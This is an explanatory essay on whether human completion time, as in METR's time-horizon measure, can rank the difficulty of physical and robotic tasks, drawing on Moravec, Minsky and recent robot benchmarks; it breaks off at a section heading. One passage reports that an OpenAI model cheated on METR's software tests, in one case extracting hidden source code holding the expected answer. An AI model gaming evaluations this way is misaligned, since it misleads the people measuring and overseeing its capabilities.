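# Human completion time as a difficulty measure for physical and robotic tasks

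## Measuring difficulty by how long a person takes

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a competent person needs to complete them. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025, and researchers and forecasters now use it widely to describe the pace of AI progress. By this measure, the strongest language models of 2026 complete software tasks that take a skilled programmer a working day or longer.

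A system with that record may still be unable to open a snack wrapper, which takes most people a few seconds. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original study, later wrote in a note for METR that Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. He gives that figure in a single line without a set of tasks to support it, so it deserves less trust than METR's software figures. Even without his figure, if a system can do hours of programming but fails at something that takes a person ten seconds, then either the short task is harder than its length suggests, or a minute of physical work does not represent the same difficulty as a minute of programming.

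### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of 170 tasks by how long they take people. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Others take about an hour, such as writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and the long ones take eight hours or more. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

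They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, scored each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P(success) is the predicted probability that the system completes a task in one attempt, t is the time a person takes to complete the task, and h is the system's time horizon in the same unit as t. Because the logarithms are base 2, log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by the slope β, so a larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. When t equals h, this difference is zero and P is one half, so METR takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives P = 0.8.

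The method borrows from the theory of educational testing. Test designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from test takers' results, but METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance, using human time alone, and estimates only h and β from the machine's results.

For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 7.5-minute task is three doublings short of the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the predicted success rate is about 86%. A ten-second task is about 8.5 doublings short (an hour is 360 times ten seconds, and log₂ 360 ≈ 8.49), so the log-odds are about 5.1 and the predicted success rate is about 99.4%. A system with a one-hour horizon should therefore almost never fail at anything a person does in ten seconds, a prediction that physical tasks test.

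In software, the time a person needs for a task roughly tracks how hard the task is for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o1 model has a time horizon of 39 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, its success rate rounded to 100%. The original GPT-4, a much weaker model, succeeded on those tasks 98% of the time.

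A slope of 0.6 is also realistic for software. The same study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and by the formula those ratios correspond to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Slopes from different papers may be in different units, however. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the same curve with an exponent, also called β, which multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the slope per doubling. Fitting choices also affect the slope. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty term in the original code made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

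The far end of the curve is the least certain. Kwa warned in his note for METR that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and the bottom separately, and that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. The 99.4% figure is therefore an extrapolation, and its decimal place means little. But a robot that failed a third of all ten-second tasks would fall short of that figure by much more than uncertainty about the tail could explain.

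### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a system runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human task time, as it would if a task were a long series of steps and any step could end the attempt. The probability of getting through then decays exponentially:

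P(success) = exp(−t/k)

Here k is the mean time between failures. The horizon h is the value at which P equals one half, so exp(−h/k) = 1/2 and h = k ln 2, or about 0.69k. The horizon is the system's half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, but measured in the time a person takes. A system with a one-hour horizon has a mean time between failures of about 87 minutes.

The two curves agree at the horizon by construction and part company away from it:

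| Human time of the task | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 7.5 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The constant-failure-rate model and the logistic curve both predict near-certain success on very short tasks, so a robot that fails at them is evidence against both. Their predictions differ widely on long tasks, where the flatter logistic curve fits the software data better. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon about one third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth.

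Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao quotes him as writing in February 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao disputes this inference. If each task has its own constant failure rate, then as tasks get longer, agents soon fail almost every attempt at the high-rate tasks but still complete low-rate ones. The success curve for all tasks combined flattens as though the risk per minute were falling, even though it is constant within each task. METR's data show something like this mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

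Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly and measure how often two runs both succeed. Applied to METR's public data, this method found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model, and it suggested rising risk for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases. The result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Zhao notes that even if those assumptions hold, risk could appear to rise only because human time tracks difficulty loosely.

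### Why time, and how well it works for software

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a co-author of METR's original study, David Rein, explained its practical reasons for choosing time. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, and AI systems soon reach its ceiling, so researchers who wanted to describe a decade of progress had to compare benchmarks by intuition. Human completion time puts models from GPT-2 to the present on a single scale. Most benchmarks also grade by expertise, so a model that solves olympiad mathematics looks like a genius even if it fails at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Timing only people who already have the necessary expertise removes it from the measure. Rein suggested that the measure then reflects something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "problematic and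 mushy".

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, yet most people would call the equation harder. Timing people who already have a skill leaves out the time they spent learning it. That omission is far larger for physical tasks, because nearly every adult has practised grasping and walking since infancy, and a robot lacks the skill that this practice produced. This is one way to understand Moravec's paradox, the observation that some adult intellectual tasks are easy for machines while a small child's perception and movement are hard for them.

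Human completion time has worked fairly well as a difficulty measure for software tasks. In the tasks Kwa and colleagues studied, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates (R² = 0.83). Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days).

Completion time leaves much of a task's difficulty unexplained. The researchers scored the tasks of a minute or more on 16 features that make work messy, including an environment that changes by itself, irreversible mistakes, and no way to check an answer. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and most have environments that don't change until the system acts. Work in a kitchen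 or on a road has several of the messy features at once, since a dropped glass stays broken and traffic keeps moving whether or not the system acts.

The study also includes a pair of tasks in which the one that takes people longer is easier for the model. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a set of research papers, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and reworded the question. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had named a report by a slightly wrong abbreviation, and o1 often searched for that exact string and then guessed. The new wording led it to search more broadly. This is one task and about a hundred runs, but it shows that an accident of wording can affect a model's success more than a doubling of human time does.

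Completion time also depends on who is timed. On a handful of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes, but the systems failed it in all of the roughly 30 runs. A horizon therefore depends on the reference person, and anyone timing physical work has to decide whether to time a practised packer or someone on their first day in the warehouse.

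Short tasks are also hard to time accurately. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took up between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For tasks of a few seconds, they had to build a special timer because their usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds. Many physical tasks take no longer than this added time.

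Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the group of timed people small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon as a forecast about jobs, but they are weaker objections to the narrower claim that, within METR's suite, longer tasks are harder. Kwa himself reports a result that is harder to reconcile with that claim. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should rise with the hours it takes, showed no correlation with a model's success, and he does not know why.

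### The latest software horizons

Recent models have long horizons, but the estimates are very imprecise. Kwa's note for METR gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

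METR warns that its current tasks cannot support measurements above 16 hours. Locating a system's horizon requires tasks that the system fails, and few tasks in the suite are long enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less.

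Cheating is a separate problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder, the horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how such runs are scored, and METR considers none of these values reliable. All of these figures predate METR's November 2026 capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For a comparison with robots, it is enough that software horizons now run to many hours.

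### Human time and running time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a system works alone. METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty and says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. The distinction matters even more for robots. If a robot takes ten minutes to fold a shirt that a person folds in one minute, the task length is one minute.

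Repeating a task for hours does not make it a longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up, and it reserves the word "task" for work that does not split so easily. By that rule, a robot that packs boxes through an eight-hour shift has shown that it can reliably repeat a job that takes seconds, but not that it has an eight-hour time horizon.

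Engineers usually state a machine's mean time between failures in its own operating hours, which must be converted to human time before h = k ln 2 gives a horizon. Suppose a robot fails on average once every 90 minutes of operation and works at a third of human speed. In 90 minutes it does work that would take a person 30 minutes, so k is 30 minutes and the horizon is about 21 minutes, provided the work is one continuous task and the failure rate stays constant.

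### Ordering, comparison and trend

Whether human time works as a yardstick for physical tasks breaks down into three questions, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether machines fail more often at physical tasks that take people longer. The slope β measures this. If β is near zero, human time does not predict difficulty, and the horizon is an artefact of the arithmetic. For example, a robot that succeeds at 70% of one-minute tasks has a horizon of 2.7 minutes if β = 0.6, but about 2,100 hours if β = 0.05.

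Even if human completion time ranks physical tasks correctly by difficulty, those tasks could still be much harder than software tasks that take a person just as long. Tasks of equal length already differ in difficulty when they are all done on a screen. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating a computer through its web pages and windows were about 50 times shorter than in other domains.

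A trend in physical horizons over the years can be meaningful even if a minute of human time represents a different difficulty in physical tasks than in other domains. If the two differ by a constant factor, the whole trend line shifts without changing the doubling time. The trend is not meaningful, however, if success barely falls as human completion time rises (β near zero), because small changes in success rate then produce very large changes in the horizon. If the imaginary robot improves from 70% to 75% on one-minute tasks, its horizon grows by about a third when β is 0.6, and more than thirtyfold when β is 0.05.

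## Why tasks people do in seconds can be hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult's level, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox takes its name from this passage, which Narayanan (2026) quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The passage compares ages and does not mention completion time, but most of what a one-year-old can do, such as reaching for a block, takes a few seconds. If machines are bad at such things, a physical task can be hard for them even when people do it quickly.

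### Old skills and new ones

Moravec drew his evidence from robotics laboratories. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled how research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, and about as fast. The best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

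Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. The kind of reasoning chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were not very good at it. They overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it, as do most animals. He concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense".

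Moravec (2000) estimates in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the retina checks about a million image regions for edges and motion ten times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each check, or more than a billion instructions per second. A person doing longhand arithmetic manages about one digit a second. So in ten seconds of looking, the retina does work that would take a computer at least ten billion instructions, while the same ten seconds of longhand yields ten digits, which a computer can produce with almost no computation.

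Human time can also make a task look much harder than it is for a machine. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 places, setting a record in 1873, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989, a new computer that was being tested produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Shanks's task took him far longer than any time horizon METR has reported, yet 1980s computers could do it easily.

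### What people fail to notice

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to a similar view by building a robot. He wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that everyday problems had turned out to be much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert began work at MIT on a machine that could stack children's blocks, which took them and their students several years. The robot had a mechanical hand with touch sensors, a television camera and hundreds of small programs, some of which only checked that a planned movement had happened. Somebody even had to give it the rule that a builder should not take the next block from the tower already under construction.

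Marvin Minsky wrote that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." He argued that conscious attention comes in mainly when other mental systems start to fail, so people notice simple processes that work badly and miss complicated ones that work well. He concluded that we can't trust our offhand judgments about which activities are simple.

METR's method times people instead of relying on offhand judgments, which answers part of this objection, but timing misses some of the same things. Minsky estimated that keeping a teacup level takes at least a hundred processes just to shape the wrist, palm and hand, all running while the person walks around and talks to friends. Processes that run in parallel don't add to the completion time, which depends on the steps a person must do one after another and on how long the movements themselves take.

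### The work done before the stopwatch starts

Moravec and Minsky were explaining why people misjudge difficulty, not writing about time horizons, but their points together strengthen the objection that timing practised adults leaves out the time they spent learning. It also leaves out the evolution that shaped physical skills long before childhood practice. A machine starts with neither, so engineers have to build or train the skill.

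The evidence about childhood is thin but hard to dispute. Minsky pointed out that small children spend weeks learning what to do with blocks, then forget that they ever had to learn. He based this on common experience and his work with a robot, not on measurements of children. The evolutionary explanation is more controversial. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of Moravec's paradox, finds it highly dubious and complains that AI researchers have a history of inventing claims about brains without a background in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, because it builds on abilities that animal brains acquired over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec also thought reasoning depends on those older abilities, but still considered it intrinsically easier. Under either explanation, an adult's completion time excludes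 the childhood learning or evolution that made the task quick.

Human completion time leaves out how people acquired a skill, but a machine does not necessarily have to repeat that process. A programmer's completion time leaves out years of education, yet it predicts machines' success at software tasks fairly well. This is probably because language models get a substitute for that education from the enormous amount of text and code that people have written. The difficulty of a task for a machine therefore depends on whether the machine has an easy way to acquire the skill, however long people took to acquire it.

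Computer vision supports this reading. People recognise a cup at a glance, using one of their oldest abilities, and vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan points out that people stopped using this example after deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Machines now had a way to learn the skill, even though it was just as old in humans as before.

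Even if physical tasks are harder for machines than software tasks that take people the same time, how well human time ranks physical tasks depends on whether the gap is about the same for all of them. Suppose that a physical task is as hard for a machine as a software task *m* times as long. If *m* were 60 for every physical task (all values here are invented), a system with a one-hour horizon in software would have a one-minute horizon in physical work, but longer physical tasks would still be harder. If *m* were instead 60 for turning a key, which takes a person five seconds, and 2 for a one-minute walk down a corridor, the key would be as hard as five minutes of software work and the walk as hard as two. Human time would then put the two physical tasks in the wrong order. Moravec's argument gives a reason to expect *m* to be large, but little indication of how much it varies from one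 physical task to another.

### A shortage of data

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robot foundation model company Physical Intelligence, explains the gap differently. It starts from the fact that language models learn from what people write to one another. Nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could put it into words anyway. Even image recognition in current systems depends largely on captions and labels, which people can easily write.

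This is Minsky's point applied to training data. People cannot program a skill they cannot describe, nor have they left a written record of it for a machine to learn from. But a robot can learn from recorded movements, including those people produce by teleoperation. The company therefore treats the paradox as a problem of scarce data. It adds that collecting a huge amount of data for every chore would be impractical, so robots also need a model with broad physical experience that can learn a new task from a few hours of examples.

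In the company's own trials, its pretrained model learned several household chores, while a standard vision-language model given the same kind of task training but no robot pretraining never succeeded. This is good evidence that experience with robots matters, but weaker evidence that more data will be enough, since the successful model still failed nearly half the time on average. Data also cannot fix every failure. One task required turning a shirt sleeve the right way out, and the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside. The company also has a financial interest in the remedy it recommends.

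### What each explanation predicts

If a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it is to automate, the oldest abilities would be automated last, and machines should not have learned to recognize objects as early as they did. Moravec also based his forecasts on computing power. He thought the machines of his day had too little of it, and that robots would retrace animal evolution as computers improved, beginning with reliable navigation at about the level of a guppy. He expected this to produce, perhaps by 2010, robots that ran at 5,000 million instructions per second and could be programmed for almost any simple chore.

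No such robot arrived, though the small robot vacuum cleaners that Moravec forecast in the same essay did. The breakthrough in vision also fits his emphasis on hardware, because it depended on graphics processors. But computing power has not been enough for household chores. Moravec estimated that imitating an entire human brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second, a figure he called a risky extrapolation. Single AI chips now perform more simple arithmetic operations per second than that, but robots still struggle to clean a greasy pan.

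The data account implies that machines will master skills in the order in which someone collects suitable data, which may have nothing to do with how long the skills take people. It does not predict when. A company that records thousands of hours of shirt folding and none of key turning should end up with a robot that folds shirts better than it turns keys, even though folding a shirt takes a person longer. Progress would also depend on spending, so a rising trend in physical time horizons might continue for as long as companies kept paying for new data, and it might speed up if experience with one task transferred well to others. Evidence against the account would be success on a well-recorded skill that stopped improving far short of reliability while the data kept growing and the hardware was adequate.

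Minsky's observation suggests that intuition will be a poor guide to which chores machines can do next, but it doesn't support a timetable. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the paradox, as people do when they cite it as a reason not to worry about sudden progress in robotics. He thinks a breakthrough there could come as abruptly as it did in vision.

### Many small risks or one hard contact

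Time can still predict difficulty if longer tasks have more steps that can fail. Suppose a robot performs each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, its failures are independent, and any failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 40 steps it is about 67%, and for 69 steps about 50%. If each step takes a person three seconds, the robot's 50% time horizon is about three and a half minutes. This is Ord's constant failure rate, applied per step instead of per minute.

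The same robot might succeed only 60% of the time at a single difficult grasp, such as picking up a thin plastic bag, which takes a person three seconds. It succeeds 82% of the time at the 20-step task, which takes a person a minute. The task that is quicker for the person is therefore harder for the robot. One step that is much harder than the rest is enough to produce this inversion, without any theory of evolution.

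Most real tasks mix the two. If a task has *n* steps, of which one is a hard contact with success rate *q* and the others each succeed at rate *p*, then

P(success) = q × pⁿ⁻¹

| Steps | Human time | Every step at 99% | One grasp at 60%, the rest at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 90% | 55% |
| 20 | 1 minute | 82% | 50% |
| 40 | 2 minutes | 67% | 41% |

The grasp lowers the robot's chance of success as much as 51 ordinary steps would, since 0.99⁵¹ is also about 60%. The grasp also flattens the relation between time and success. When a task grows from 10 steps to 20, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.75 without the grasp and by only 0.21 with it. Those would be the measured slopes (β) over that range.

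Task length predicts difficulty well if hard contacts occur at a steady rate, such as once every ten steps, because longer tasks then contain more of them. It also predicts difficulty fairly well if every task has one contact of about the same difficulty. It fails when tasks differ mainly in their hardest contact. For example, one ten-second chore might include a grasp that succeeds 60% of the time, while another has only easy steps. That difference would affect difficulty more than another minute of ordinary steps.

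Hard contacts also make trends difficult to read, because a modest improvement in one skill can look like a nineteenfold advance. In a task made only of ordinary steps, halving the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon, from 69 steps to about 138. If every task also includes one hard grasp, and ordinary steps fail 1% of the time, raising the grasp's success rate from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon from a single step to about 19. Below 50% there is no horizon, because the robot fails more often than not at tasks of any length.

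All of this assumes that a failed step is final. If the robot can retry the 60% grasp and the attempts are independent, it succeeds within two tries 84% of the time and within three tries 94% of the time. The extra attempts take robot time but don't change the task's human time. The robot can try again if a bag slips back onto the table, but not if it drops an egg, and retrying doesn't help if its gripper is too wide for a sleeve. The steps that matter most are therefore those where failure is both likely and impossible to undo, and human time doesn't measure either property.

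### Was the paradox ever tested?

Narayanan says nobody has shown the paradox to be true. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other, and he says nobody has done this. He also thinks the examples people cite are a biased selection, because AI researchers concentrate on problems they find interesting.

Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, so nobody discusses it. Predicting stock prices or deciphering a lost script is hard for both, and serious researchers mostly leave such problems alone. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer, which is easier for people, and searching the web, which is easier for machines. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, human and machine difficulty would be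 uncorrelated. Among the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, the correlation would be perfectly negative, but only because the other 50 had been excluded.

Another essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes a similar argument. Its examples include single-digit arithmetic and repetitive labor, which are easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting, which is hard for both. It still treats the paradox as a useful observation that needs rewording. Moravec's 1988 sentence about checkers and one-year-olds could be defended on the grounds that it never claimed to cover every task, but that defence doesn't work for his later claim that reasoning is easier than perception and action in an absolute sense.

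Narayanan instead draws the line between closed settings with fixed rules and open ones. Chess is closed, and so is a factory station where every part arrives in the same position. In 1991 Moravec already listed spot welding, spray painting and electronics assembly as profitable work for robots, so not all physical tasks were hard for machines even then. Narayanan considers open-ended reasoning in law and science unsolved. Since he wrote, METR has measured time horizons of 16 hours or more on software tasks, which suggest that machine reasoning is stronger than he allowed. These results do not refute him, because software often permits a quick check of whether an answer works, and he suggests that the lack of such checks limits reasoning in fields like law.

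The selection effect is a good reason to reject the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is a much weaker defense of using one scale for both software and physical work. If a system with a one-hour horizon often fails a substantial class of ten-second tasks, that contradicts such a scale, even if researchers deliberately looked for those tasks.

The choice of benchmark tasks can make human time look like a worse measure of physical difficulty than it is. People who design robot benchmarks have little reason to include short tasks that robots always complete, such as pressing a large button, or long ones that they never complete, such as renovating a bathroom. Without these tasks, a benchmark can show almost no relationship between human time and robot success, even if longer physical tasks are generally harder. A fair test would draw its tasks from a record of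 what people do with their hands in an ordinary day, and would fix the list before trying any of them on a robot.

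## Simulated robot tasks and the first horizon estimates

METR first tried to apply its time-horizon measure to robots in July 2025. It used RLBench, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does tabletop jobs such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. It took overall success rates on 18 of these tasks from a public leaderboard instead of running its own robot trials. It assumed that a person would need as long for each task as the demonstration that comes with it.

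METR shows the RLBench horizon and its trend only on charts and gives no figure for either in the text. Its summary covers software, mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and driving, but not robot arms. The omission was reasonable, because the estimate assumes a relation between human completion time and difficulty that would first have to be demonstrated for robots.

### A borrowed slope

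METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope (β), so fitting it requires success rates on tasks of different lengths. An overall score can't determine both, so METR set β to 0.6, the average for its software tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the reported one. This procedure produces a horizon whether or not longer RLBench tasks are harder.

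The horizon estimate depends heavily on the chosen slope, β. According to Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, the best RLBench method had reached a success rate of 89.4% by early 2026, which gives log-odds of ln(0.894/0.106), or about 2.13. If every task took a person ten seconds, the horizon would be 10 × 2^(2.13/β) seconds.

| Assumed slope (β) | Horizon implied by 89.4% on ten-second tasks |
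|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34 seconds |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes |
| 0.25 | 1 hour |
| 0.1 | 10 months |

The trend is just as sensitive, since halving the assumed slope doubles the apparent speed of progress.

When METR had scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it guarded against this by excluding any benchmark where more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. For example, it found the link between length and difficulty too weak to support a horizon for video understanding. It could not apply the check to RLBench because it had only overall scores there.

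The shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation on METR's own software tasks, as expected, since the assumed slope came from those tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a much steeper slope, METR found that the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On robot tasks, it could overestimate or underestimate the horizon.

The human times are also doubtful. RLBench makes its demonstrations with a motion planner, a program that steers the simulated arm through points the task's designer chose, so their length measures how fast the arm follows its path rather than how long a person would take. The trend would still hold if people were faster than the arm by the same factor on every task, but they probably aren't. An arm may move slowly across a table that a hand crosses in half a second, then fit a peg about as fast as a person would.

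METR listed task-level success data for RLBench and three other benchmarks first among its future experiments. Papers on RLBench methods commonly report a score for each task, so the comparison would not require new robot runs. The estimate of β would still be loose, because there are only 18 tasks and most are short.

### From tabletop tasks to whole chores

BEHAVIOR-1K's tasks are much longer. They are simulated household activities that typically take minutes and require a robot to move around a home, find objects and change their state. The *AI Index 2026* reports a best full-task success rate of 12.4%, compared with 89.4% on RLBench. The success rate is lower on the longer tasks, as expected if human completion time measures difficulty.

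METR notes that two benchmarks in the same field can give a rough slope, though differences between their tasks distort it. The RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K scores are about 4.09 apart in log-odds. If a typical RLBench task takes a person ten seconds and a typical BEHAVIOR-1K activity takes seven minutes, the activity is 5.4 doublings longer and the slope, β, is about 0.76. With 20 seconds and four minutes, β is 1.14. Both values suggest that human completion time predicts difficulty at least as strongly in robotics as in software. But both calculations assume that task length explains the entire gap, even though the scores come from different robot systems. If other differences account for half the gap, the first estimate falls to 0.38.

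Strict scoring should not count as one of these differences, because RLBench also requires complete success, as does a time horizon. Partial credit would make robots look far more capable at BEHAVIOR-1K. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, tested language models as planners on tidying tasks with about 14 subgoals each. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus met roughly three quarters of the subgoals on tabletop tasks but completed only 21% of the tasks. The slope should include this effect, because the main reason to expect time to predict difficulty at all is that a long chore has more parts that can go wrong.

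The effect of navigation is harder to judge. In Wang and Li's tests, moving between rooms did not consistently lower success. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often on the indoor tasks than on the tabletop ones (80% against 57%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded less often (42% against 63%). But moving to another room took only a single command, which the simulator carried out perfectly, whereas a robot in BEHAVIOR-1K has to steer its base and then reach for things from wherever it stopped.

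Variety probably matters more than length. The leading RLBench methods are trained on demonstrations of the same 18 tasks they are tested on, and familiarity can make a large difference even when tasks are equally long. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence, on 45 simulated tasks. It then completed 17% of attempts at those tasks and none at 15 tasks it had not trained on.

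A better test would hold the robot, the training and the scoring fixed, and compare success with human time task by task. The RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K totals don't allow this comparison. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer, although they were designed to study other sources of difficulty.

### Keeping track of hidden and moving objects

Wang and Li argue that neither the number of actions nor the number of subgoals captures what makes a long household task hard. They give the example of putting a lipstick into a bag, which is simple if the lipstick is in view but harder if it could be in any of several drawers or if someone moves it partway through.

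The proposed alternative, the task-state horizon, describes a task rather than an AI system and consists of three numbers. The first is the longest stretch of steps over which the robot must remember a fact before using it for the last time. The second is the largest number of moves, such as opening drawers, needed to reveal any single fact. The third is the number of known facts that become false because the surroundings change.

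To test the idea, Wang and Li built 84 scenes. They ran each scene once undisturbed and once with each of six disturbances, such as a failed action or an object moved to the wrong place. They gave the resulting 588 episodes to 15 models. The shortest solutions averaged about 22 actions, and the models could take up to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 78% of tabletop episodes and 83% of indoor ones. Of the six disturbances, blocking the view of an object lowered average success the most, by 10.4 percentage points on tabletops and 4.4 indoors.

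Across scenes, the number of actions and the number of subgoals correlated only moderately with success. On tabletops, success correlated more strongly (0.69) with the share of attempted actions that were possible at that moment. Indoors, the strongest correlation (−0.71) was with the share of actions that needlessly repeated earlier ones. Wang and Li take these results as support for their approach, but both shares are measured from the models' own runs. A model that has lost track of a task will attempt impossible actions and repeat itself, so these are symptoms of failure. Unlike human time, they can't be used to rate a task's difficulty before a model attempts it.

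Human time may also measure difficulty better than the action count did. The shortest solution assumes that the planner knows where the lipstick is, whereas a timed person would have to search the drawers, and their time would include that search. Human time would hardly reflect the effort of remembering, though, since keeping a drawer's contents in mind takes a person almost no extra time. Some of the models' forgetting came from the test itself, because they saw only the current view and their 16 most recent actions.

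These tests also leave out physical skill. The models read a description of the visible objects and chose commands such as "open drawer", which worked whenever the drawer was closed and within reach. If any failed action ended the task and every action were equally likely to fail, GPT-5.5's 78% success rate on tasks of about 22 actions would imply about 99% reliability per action. When Wang and Li replaced the descriptions with simulated camera images in two tabletop tasks, success fell substantially. A strong model can therefore manage a long series of actions when it doesn't have to see or grasp the objects itself.

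### When the clock keeps running

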